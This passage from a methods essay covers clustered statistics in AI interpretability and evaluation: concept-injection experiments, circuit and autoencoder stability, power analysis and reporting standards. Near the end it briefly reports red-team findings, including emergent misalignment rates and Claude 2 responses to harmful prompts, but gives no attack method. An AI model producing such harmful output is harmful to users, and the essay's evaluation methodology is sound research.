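The standard deviation of the recorded rates is a standard error for these ten concepts. It already includes the randomness from sampling replies, because each repetition has new replies. Because of the third step, this bootstrap needs more compute than the earlier ones, which only reused old outcomes. Twenty repetitions of the ten-concept experiment take 4,000 runs.

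For a claim about concepts in general, the spread among the ten detection rates already includes most of the extraction error. Vector D's 60% depends partly on its texts, and new concepts would come with new texts. But all ten vectors are computed by subtracting the same baseline average, so an unusual set of baseline words shifts them all in the same direction, which the spread doesn't show. In each repetition, the researcher should therefore redraw the baseline words once and use them for all ten concepts.

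The extraction error matters more for a claim about only these ten concepts. The earlier standard error of 2.1 points treats the vectors as fixed. Suppose that new texts typically change a concept's detection rate by a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error for the ten concepts is then

√( 15² / 10 + 2.1² ) = 5.2 points

If the researcher extracts five vectors per concept from separate texts and samples four replies with each, the total is still 200 trials, but the standard error falls to about 3.0 points.

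### Circuits that change with the data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) applied this kind of bootstrap to circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that researchers identify as responsible for a task. To find one, researchers score each connection's importance on many example prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. The paper redrew the example prompts 100 times and repeated the whole search each time, for three tasks and three small models.

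Méloux and colleagues compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to sharing 89%. Changing the search settings could have an even larger effect. On one task, the circuit found with one combination of settings had an index of only 0.086 with the median circuit.

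The 100 circuits form 4,950 pairs, but each circuit belongs to 99 of them, so a standard error that treated the 4,950 overlaps as independent would be far too small.

Some of the instability comes from the method and some from the model. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a better formula for scoring connections to reduce the variation between samples. They also extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 sentences that posed the same task in different templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. A better formula can't remove that difference, so claims about the task in general require treating templates as clusters.

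Méloux and colleagues found more agreement when they paraphrased the prompts, with an average index of 0.799, excluding the verb task. Their results may differ because they averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between sentences.

### Autoencoders that learn different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the effect of the starting weights. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order. They paired each feature with a counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted the pair as shared only if the two had similar weights both for detecting the feature and for writing it back into the activations.

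Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For larger autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

With more seeds, researchers can estimate how often each feature reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and looked for each feature of one autoencoder in the other 95. The seeds are independent, so the binomial intervals apply to any single feature. For example, if a feature appears in none of the 95, the upper limit on its chance of reappearing is about 3% by the rule of three.

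The average chance of reappearing was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42% from Pythia, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

Removing the features that rarely reappeared harmed the reconstruction of the activations much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of the unstable ones. As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every autoencoder. This suggests that each autoencoder divides the same region differently, so the region may be real even if the individual features are arbitrary.

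A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But in one setup, only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference with 5 million tokens, and 29% did with 50 million.

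If a researcher tests 500 features from one autoencoder, all 500 are nested in a single seed. Training four more autoencoders with different seeds gives a rough check of which features reappear. A feature that reappears in 95% of seeds has an 81% chance of being in all four, and one that reappears in 5% of seeds has the same chance of being in none.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

All the trials a researcher runs on one model count as a single observation about models trained by the same recipe. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *The MultiBERTs* by training Google's early language model BERT 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of training text. They also introduced the multi-bootstrap, which resamples models and test items separately, as the crossed bootstrap does with concepts and prompts. If each model has several runs, the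 researcher averages them before resampling.

Sellam and colleagues studied gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They trained five classifiers on top of each BERT model, so their 125 classifiers came from only 25 independent models. They measured bias as the correlation between a system's behaviour on 60 occupations and the real share of women in each. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the training seed, so a study of a single BERT could have found either slight or strong bias.

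Further training on text with swapped pronouns reduced the correlation by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001). This comparison was paired, since each model served as its own baseline. Sellam and colleagues then tested whether training from scratch on the swapped text reduced the bias further. The extra reduction was about 0.06, and its p-value depended on what they resampled.

| Redrawn in the bootstrap | p-value |
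|---|---|
| Training seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Only the last row supports a claim about new training runs and new occupations, and it isn't significant.

Few researchers can train a large model 25 times. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 small once on ordinary English and once on English with every sentence reversed. The final prediction error was up to 2.25 times as high for reversed English. Wang and Ma report this as a description and caution that one run per condition rules out formal inference. A gap that large would be surprising if only the seed differed, but we can't tell how surprising from this experiment, even with more test sentences.

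Repeating only the stage of training that the claim is about takes less compute. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* investigated which stage enables a model to detect injected concepts. The open model OLMo-3.1-32B has one public version for each stage. Its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was −11.5 points after it learned to imitate example answers, and +9.8 points after direct preference optimization, in which a model learns to prefer one of two answers. The researchers then ran preference training on OLMo and on Gemma, and both models could then distinguish injections from controls. These repetitions support the claim about training better than more trials on the public versions would.

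### From one model to another

Even a result that holds for every seed of one model may not hold for other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers should say in what respect they expect a finding to carry over, and lists five possibilities:

- **Function:** components in both models do the same job.
- **Position:** they are at a similar depth.
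- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar geometric structures in the weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that look back at the previous word, using nine training seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. In all 36 models, such heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they settled in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Another Pythia model would therefore probably develop these heads at a similar time, but not necessarily in the same layer.

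Trott also compared the heads' development in every pair of models. The average correlation between the curves was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The regression on these correlations treats pairs as independent although each model appears in many of them, so its standard errors are probably too small.

Zou and colleagues studied three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In each, they found one group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports an injection, and another, in a later layer, that affects which position it names. The later group was 67%, 53% and 60% of the way through the layers, so its depth was only roughly similar across families.

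Finding this mechanism in all three models is limited evidence about models in general. Even if the three were a random sample, up to 63% of models could lack it under the exact form of the rule of three. They are not a random sample, since all three are small open models with similar designs.

### The same template in training and test data

More seeds and wider intervals can't correct a biased estimate. Suppose a researcher builds 1,000 sentences from ten templates, trains a probe on 800 chosen at random and tests it on the other 200. Every template will almost certainly appear in both sets. The probe can then score well by learning the peculiarities of each template, and redrawing the test sentences won't reveal this because they all come from templates the probe was trained on.

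The remedy is to put all of a template's sentences in either the training set or the test set, for example by training on seven templates and testing on the other three. The test score then measures performance on new templates, and its confidence interval should be calculated with the three templates as clusters. Three clusters are too few for a precise interval, so researchers who plan to use a probe need many templates.

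When concepts are crossed with prompts, the test set needs both new concepts and new prompts. Zou and colleagues made separate sets of prompts for calibration, training, validation and testing, each with 30 groups of ten words. No word appears in more than one set, and the training, validation and test sets also use different concepts. In one analysis within the validation set, they computed a direction in the activations from half the concepts combined with half the word groups, and tested it on the other halves. This leaves half of the trials unused, because they combine a concept used to compute the direction with a new word group, or the reverse.

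Even with a clean split, a result describes only the population that was split. Before splitting the concepts, Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 that the model located best on the calibration prompts. The average test accuracies of 44% to 66% therefore apply to new concepts that pass the same screening, and accuracy for words in general would be lower.

### Cross-validation folds are not independent

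When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, train a probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. The five scores are not independent, because any two of the probes share three quarters of their training data, so an unusual set of examples affects several scores at once. Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √5 therefore doesn't give a reliable standard error.

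Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate this error correctly on average for every kind of data from a single round of cross-validation. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, had proposed an approximate correction for repeated random splits. If J is the number of splits and S² is the variance of their scores, then

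corrected variance = ( 1/J + test size / training size ) × S²

Researchers also apply this correction to cross-validation folds. Suppose five-fold cross-validation gives scores of 70%, 74%, 78%, 80% and 83%, with an average of 77% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The naive standard error is 5.1/√5, or 2.3 points. The corrected one is 5.1 × √(1/5 + 1/4), or 3.4 points, where 1/4 is the ratio of test to training data. The gap grows when the cross-validation is repeated. Ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 scores, and the naive standard error is then about 3.5 times smaller than the corrected one.

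The correction doesn't help if related examples are in different folds. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used five-fold cross-validation to test whether a classifier could tell from a concept vector whether Gemma would detect it often, and the balanced accuracy was 75.6%. Most of the 500 concepts came from 20 semantic categories. Each fold had a similar balance of concepts above and below the detection threshold, but a category could be split across folds, so the accuracy could be lower for new categories. The researchers also chose that threshold, 32%, because it gave the best cross-validated score, which makes the result slightly optimistic. Leaving out whole categories and choosing the threshold again within each training set would avoid both problems.

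### Choosing the layer and strength

Trying many settings and reporting the best one exaggerates the result. Suppose a researcher tests 15 layers at four strengths, with 50 independent trials for each combination, and the true detection rate is 40% for all 60 combinations. Each measured rate has a standard error of 6.9 points. The highest of the 60 will be about 56% on average, or 28 detections in 50 trials. The Wilson interval for that result is 42% to 69%, which excludes the true rate of 40%.

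The remedy is to choose the setting using some concepts and prompts and report the rate on others. For Qwen, Zou and colleagues compared 288 combinations of layer and strength using 1,000 common words and the calibration prompts. They then excluded those words from the later experiments and tested on new prompts. Any chance variation that may have raised the chosen combination's calibration score therefore couldn't raise its test score.

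*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* chose the layer and strength with the highest success rate in Gemma and used them throughout. The bias from choosing the best setting is probably small in a large experiment like the one with 500 concepts, because its detection rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If every setting uses the same concepts, an easy set also raises all the rates together, so it has little influence on which setting has the highest rate.

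### A judge that every trial shares

When one judge model grades all the replies, its mistakes affect every trial. To correct for them, a person grades a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Let s be the share of real detections that the judge accepts, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly accepts. A standard correction from medical testing is

true rate = (judged rate − f) / (s − f)

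Suppose a person grades 100 replies and finds 40 real detections. The judge accepted 38 of these and 6 of the other 60, so s is 95% and f is 10%. The judged rate of 42% then becomes 0.32 / 0.85, or 37.6%.

If we treat the 100 replies as independent, the uncertainty in s and f adds a standard error of about 3.2 points. For a claim about vectors A to J, the total standard error rises from 2.1 to 4.1 points. Only more human grading can reduce the part that comes from the judge. For a claim about concepts in general, the total is 15.8 points, almost all of it from the choice of concepts.

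A paired comparison removes this bias only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both conditions. Suppose the true rate is 37.6% in both, but one condition produces garbled replies, which raise the judge's false positive rate f from 10% to 20%. The judged rate in that condition then rises from 42% to about 48%, which looks like an effect of the condition. The person therefore has to grade replies from every condition.

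Zou and colleagues avoid the judge's errors by restricting the model's answers to ten position labels and "none", which a program can score. But this changes the task, because a model that can pick out a position from a list may still be unable to describe an injected concept in its own words.

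## Planning and reporting a study with nested trials

With 200 trials on ten concepts, no method of analysis can estimate the general detection rate precisely. The numbers of concepts, prompts and replies, which the researcher chooses before the first trial, affect the width of the confidence interval far more than the choice between valid interval methods does.

### Four sources of variance

When every concept runs with every prompt, the variance of the average detection rate has four parts. For k concepts, j prompts and m replies per combination,

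variance of the average = V_concept / k + V_prompt / j + V_combination / (k × j) + V_reply / (k × j × m)

V_concept and V_prompt measure how much detection rates differ between concepts and between prompts. V_combination measures how much the rate for one concept under one prompt differs from what their separate effects predict. V_reply measures the randomness of a single reply. Collecting more replies for the same concepts and prompts reduces only V_reply's contribution to the variance of the estimate.

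For the earlier table of ten concepts and four prompts, the analysis of variance gives 0.168 for concepts, 0.014 for prompts, 0.008 for combinations and 0.075 for replies. We can use these values to compare plans before running any of them.

| Plan | Concepts | Prompts | Trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 5 replies per combination | 10 | 4 | 200 | 14.4 points |
| Ten times the replies | 10 | 4 | 2,000 | 14.3 points |
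| More concepts, 1 reply per combination | 50 | 4 | 200 | 8.5 points |
| Five separate blocks of 10 concepts × 4 prompts, 1 reply each | 50 | 20 | 200 | 6.7 points |
| Four prompts of its own for every concept, 1 reply each | 50 | 200 | 200 | 6.2 points |

Running 1,800 more replies lowers the standard error by a tenth of a point, while spreading the original 200 trials over 50 concepts lowers it by six points. The four prompts then account for nearly half of the variance, and unless the researcher adds more prompts, the standard error can't fall below 5.9 points, however many concepts the study uses.

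In the last two plans, concepts no longer all share the same prompts. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, recommend this for psychology experiments in which people respond to words or pictures. For the same number of responses, an experiment that gives each person different words is more powerful than one that gives everybody the same words, because it includes more words. There may not be enough suitable words to do this, so they suggest a compromise: repeat a small crossed design several times, with new people and new words each time. The plan with five blocks does this with concepts and prompts.

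Giving each concept its own prompts also makes the analysis easier, because prompts are then nested in concepts and grouping the trials by concept keeps all related trials together. The standard errors in the table are rough forecasts, because the variance between prompts is estimated from four prompts.

### The best number of replies per concept

Suppose there is one prompt, and preparing a concept costs as much as c trials. A concept with m replies then costs c + m, so a budget of B trials pays for B / (c + m) concepts. The variance of the average is

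variance = (V_between + V_within / m) × (c + m) / B

where V_between and V_within are the variances between and within concepts. Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on m. One is m × V_between, which grows with m, and the other is c × V_within / m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

best m = √( c × V_within / V_between ) = √( c × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

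| Cost of a concept | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trial | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 trials | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 trials | 44 | 20 | 7 |

When ρ is 0.65 and adding a concept takes as many resources as running 20 trials, the best number of trials per concept is about 3. Any number from 2 to 5 needs at most 3% more resources for the same precision, while 20 needs 51% more.

Spreading 200 trials over 67 concepts, with three replies each, lowers the standard error from 13.2 points to 5.5, but it requires preparing 57 more concepts. If preparing a concept takes as much work as running 20 trials, the original experiment took the equivalent of 400 trials and the larger one would take about 1,540. With the same work as the original, the researcher could have tested 17 concepts with three replies each, for a standard error of 10.8 points.

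In concept injection, the larger experiment may be practical, because extracting one more vector with Lindsey's method takes no more computing than one trial. By the formula, the best design is then one reply per concept, and using 200 randomly chosen words with one reply each lowers the standard error to 3.5 points. The formula matters more when each concept takes substantial work, such as training a vector, writing a prompt by hand or paying people to check the material.

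One reply per concept is too few to estimate ρ, which requires at least two. Even three replies give little information about any single concept. For example, a concept that the model detects half the time will give three identical outcomes in a quarter of experiments. A claim about a fixed set of concepts also needs a different plan, because its error comes only from variation in the replies.

### Resampling answers, and leaving the temperature alone

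Miller gives a rule for benchmarks that leads to the same place. If a model answers each question K times, the variance of the average score over n questions is

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Increasing K barely reduces the total variance once the second term is much smaller than the first. In Miller's example, each question's chance of a correct answer is drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. For the ten concept vectors, the largest possible reduction is 35%, and five replies per vector give 28%.

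If the model gives its answer in the first token, the researcher can remove the randomness of the answers entirely by reading off the probability of that token instead of sampling it. This would work for a plain yes or no to "Do you detect an injected thought?", but not when a judge has to read a free-text reply.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero as another way to do this, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. If each of the ten vectors gave its more common outcome every time, vectors A to D would score 100% and the other six 0%. The average would change from 42% to 40%, and the standard error for concepts in general would rise from 13.2 to 16.3 points. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that outputs can still vary at temperature zero, for example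 because of how a provider groups requests into batches.

### How many concepts a comparison needs

The power of an experiment is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two conditions that share their concepts, Miller's formula becomes

concepts needed = 7.85 × (V_effect + V₁ / K + V₂ / K) / (difference to detect)²

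V_effect is the variance of the true effect across concepts, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of single replies in the two conditions, and K is the number of replies per concept in each condition. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power.

Suppose a researcher wants to detect an average change of 10 points in detection rate from a new wording. The change varies across concepts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and replies vary as much as they did for the ten vectors.

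| Replies per concept and wording | Concepts needed | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 352 |
| 5 | 61 | 610 |
| 20 | 39 | 1,560 |
| No limit | 32 | No limit |

With fewer than 32 concepts, no number of replies gives 80% power. The true minimum is slightly higher, because the formula takes its multiplier from the normal distribution instead of the t distribution.

In an example, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models, and recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the differences. It should be 1/12, because the example's scores are uniformly distributed with a correlation of 0.5. This correction reduces the number of questions to 727, which doesn't change the advice much.

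The variances usually come from a pilot run or an earlier experiment with several replies per concept. Miller adds that anyone who estimates them from part of a dataset should sample whole clusters, because sampling single questions at random would hide most of the correlation within clusters.

### The power ceiling

Judd and colleagues show that when an experiment samples two kinds of unit, increasing the size of only one sample may never give adequate power, though many researchers assume it eventually will. In one field they mention, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 "targets", meaning the people, words or pictures that participants respond to.

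They plot power for an experiment that compares two groups of targets, with a true difference of half a standard deviation. If there are eight targets in total and differences between targets make up 30% of the variance, their settings imply a maximum power of about 20%, even with unlimited participants. With 32 targets, the maximum is about 70%.

The same happens with concepts and replies. Suppose a researcher compares five food words with five animal words, and the model really detects foods 30 percentage points more often. If concepts vary as much as the ten vectors do, the power can't exceed about 18%, however many replies the researcher collects. The researcher needs about 30 words in each category to reach 80% power.

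Judd and colleagues also advise enlarging the smaller sample first if the two kinds of unit vary about equally, because ten more units help a sample of 10 more than a sample of 300. If one kind varies much more than the other, the extra units should usually be of that kind. Wherever possible, each unit should appear in both conditions. Using units that are more alike also raises power, but the results then apply to a narrower range of units. For example, researchers who study faces often edit out beards and other peculiarities, and their results then apply only to faces edited in that way.

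Measuring rare outcomes, such as false alarms, takes far larger samples. By the rule of three, establishing an upper limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent trials with no events. Comparing two models is even harder. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output needs about 3,700 prompts per model to detect a drop in the rate of such output from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. If the prompts came from templates with 25 prompts each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the test would need about 12,500 prompts per model.

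### Choosing settings on separate concepts

A plan also has to reserve concepts for choosing the layer, the strength and the prompt, because measuring the best setting on the data used to choose it exaggerates the result. The International Network advises dividing the items into three non-overlapping sets: two to five items for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the published result. The evaluators shouldn't look at the last set until tuning is over.

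These proportions suit a benchmark with thousands of questions better than an experiment with a hundred concepts. With three replies per concept, the standard error is 8.9 points if 25 concepts remain for the final run and 5.2 points if 75 remain. Choosing a setting usually needs fewer concepts than estimating a rate, because every setting runs on the same concepts and the differences between concepts largely cancel. It therefore makes sense to reverse the split for a small experiment. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each set is what usually matters. Whatever the split, the researcher should divide whole concepts between the sets, not single trials.

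### Reporting rules in force and proposed

Miller proposes the most concrete format, a results table that gives the number of questions, the number of clusters, and the score with its standard error in parentheses. For a comparison, the table also gives the difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the two sets of scores. Here is the format applied to the ten vectors and the two wordings, with t intervals.

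| | Trials | Concepts | Detection rate or difference | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 200 | 10 | 42.0% (13.2) | 12% to 72% | |
| Wording 2 | 200 | 10 | 49.5% (13.5) | 19% to 80% | |
| Difference | 400 | 10 | +7.5 points (2.0) | 3.0 to 12.0 | 0.99 |

The table makes clear that the 200 trials came from ten concepts. But it has a column for only one kind of cluster, so a crossed experiment needs another column for prompts. Readers also have to infer whether the claim is about these ten concepts or about concepts in general.

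Government guidance addresses that second problem. NIST asks evaluators to define which accuracy they are measuring, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a separate draft of voluntary practices, which has a section on analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, builds on that draft. It tells evaluators to run several trials per item, use a power analysis to choose the number of items, and report standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals. It does not specify how to calculate one interval from several trials per item, which is the step where pseudoreplication happens.

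Conference rules are more binding, at least formally. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, rejects any submission without its checklist, on which authors state whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, authors should name the "factors of variability" behind the error bars, explain how they calculated the bars, state their assumptions, and say whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also discuss how violations of their assumptions, including independence, might affect the results. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, and doing so is generally not grounds for rejection.

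A researcher could follow these guidelines carefully and still publish the wrong interval, because the checklist has no item for the number of independent units in the experiment. A report of the ten-concept experiment could accurately state that its error bars capture the random sampling of replies, come from the binomial formula and assume independent trials, and the standard error would still be 3.5 points.

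Some researchers think the checklist is already too long. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, agrees that it is good to check whether a result varies wildly between runs, but complains of a "statistics creep" that began in 2023. The complaint has some merit, since researchers tend to give routine answers to a page of general questions. Asking for the number of clusters would be a better addition than another guideline about error bars, because reviewers can compare that number with the claim.

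For interpretability data, it is often most useful to average before testing. Suppose a study measures how two internal quantities are related across thousands of tokens in each of 20 replies. Pooling all the tokens would give a tiny p-value even if the relationship were positive in 11 replies and negative in nine. It is better to compute one correlation per reply, then report the average and the number that are positive. If 17 of the 20 are positive, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.003 without requiring a model of how neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

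### Papers that name their unit of inference

The unit of inference is the unit that an analysis treats as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* states in its methods section that its unit is the prompt, and it reports both results where a finer unit gives a different one. Its main rate of harmful answers is 27.7%, from 2,100 answers to 83 prompts, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would have given an interval of 25.8% to 29.6%.

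The paper also gives enough detail to show that the 83 prompts received unequal numbers of answers. In each of three training runs, eight prompts received 50 answers each and the other 75 received four each. The eight prompts supplied 1,200 of the 2,100 answers, so they outweigh the other 75 combined in an average over all answers. A paper with unequal clusters should report their sizes as well as their number.

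Keough's study of sycophancy and Żatuchin's study of recommendations, both from 2026, report the intraclass correlation and the effective sample size, which lets readers correct the confidence intervals themselves.

### Four prompts out of 328

Kaur describes a case in which the missing unit changes what a safety result means. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, released with the model, reports a test on 328 harmful prompts. In four cases, the model's response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, so they scored 1,640 responses.

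Four out of 328 prompts is a rate of 1.2%, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% if the prompts are independent. This is the rate at which prompts lead to harmful responses when the model answers each one five times. Kaur argues that a claim about deployment concerns the rate per response, since users receive responses. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate that rate. It does report that in one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were affected.

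We can still put limits on the rate per response in the sample. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between four and 20 harmful responses, and the rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Dividing four by 1,640 gives only the lower limit, because four is the number of flagged prompts and 1,640 is the number of responses.

The rate per prompt is useful because an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly, and then it matters whether any of the responses is harmful. But this rate depends on the number of responses sampled per prompt. A prompt that produces a harmful response 20% of the time has a 20% chance of being flagged with one response and a 67% chance with five. The rates in two model cards therefore can't be compared if they are based on different numbers of responses per prompt.

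Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one rate of harmful behaviour reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents described how the trials were related. The review is preliminary, but it suggests that the Claude 2 card was more informative than most.

Kaur proposes a template for reporting tests that find nothing harmful. It includes the trial unit, the number of trials and events counted in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, ρ and the effective sample size. The unit needs to be chosen carefully when people adapt their attacks. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and only a fresh start with a different expert counts as a second. The same applies to a researcher who rewords a prompt until the model names the injected concept.

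The rule in Kaur's template against using the effective sample size in a Clopper-Pearson interval is stricter than necessary. Kaur's reason is that the interval requires a whole number of trials, but the formula also works for fractions, as in Korn and Graubard's interval. Kaur is right that the result is an approximation and that a beta-binomial model accounts for the clustering more directly.

### A proposed standard

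The table below combines these rules with the methods described earlier. No conference or agency has adopted this combination. The right-hand column shows how each item would read in a paper on the ten vectors.

| What to report | For the ten-concept experiment |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The average detection rate for new concepts chosen in the same way |
| Counts at every level, with cluster sizes | 1 model, 1 prompt, 10 concepts, 1 vector per concept, 20 replies per vector |
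| Nested or crossed | Replies nested in vectors, nothing crossed |
| Interval method and clustering level | t interval on the log-odds scale, clustered by concept, 9 degrees of freedom |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.65, or 0.58 to 0.72 when leaving out one vector at a time |
| Result for every cluster | A plot of the ten detection rates |
| Exclusions and selection steps | How the researcher chose the words, layer and strength, and how many replies were unusable |
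| Trial-level data | A file with one row per trial |

Most of this fits into three or four sentences and a figure. The data file needs columns for the concept, the vector, the prompt, the layer, the strength, the reply, the judge's score and the reason for any exclusion. Readers can then calculate an interval for a claim that isn't in the paper, or check whether one concept dominates the result. The paper has to explain how the words were chosen, because the file doesn't show that.

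For evaluations, the most important items to report are the estimand, the counts and the selection steps. A company or regulator may act on a single percentage, so it needs to know what that is a percentage of and how many settings the evaluators tried first. Evaluators often can't release the questions, because future models might train on them, but they can still publish scores under anonymous question labels. If they can't do that either, readers can check the interval from ρ and the cluster sizes.

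For interpretability experiments, the most important things to report are the clustering level and the results for every cluster. These experiments often have only a few dozen concepts, so a single plot can show all of them. An average may describe none of them well. For example, a steering vector that backfires on half the inputs can have an average effect near zero. Trial-level data are the next most important, and they can usually be shared because the words and vectors are rarely secret.

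An abstract is too short for the whole list, but it can include the estimand, the number of clusters and an interval that accounts for variation between concepts, as in "42% of trials on ten concepts (95% interval for new concepts: 18% to 71%)".

### The same result, reported twice

A paper that counts trials as independent might report the ten-concept experiment like this:

> The model detected injected concepts in 42% of trials (n = 200, 95% CI 35% to 49%), significantly less than half the time (p = 0.02).

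A paper that follows the standard, with invented details for the selection steps, would report it like this:

> We injected one concept vector for each of ten common nouns and sampled 20 replies per vector. We picked the nouns by hand before running any trials, and chose the layer and strength using 20 other nouns. We used the same prompt and judge throughout and excluded no replies. The model detected the injection in 42% of the 200 trials. For new concepts chosen in the same way, the 95% interval is 18% to 71% (t interval on the log-odds scale, clustered by concept, 9 degrees of freedom). For these ten vectors alone, it is 38% to 46%. Detections ranged from 20 of 20 for one vector to 0 of 20 for three (intraclass correlation 0.65), and the figure shows all ten rates. Ten concepts are too few to tell whether the model detects more or less than half of such concepts. Neither interval covers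 other prompts, other models or mistakes by the judge. The data file contains all the replies and their scores.
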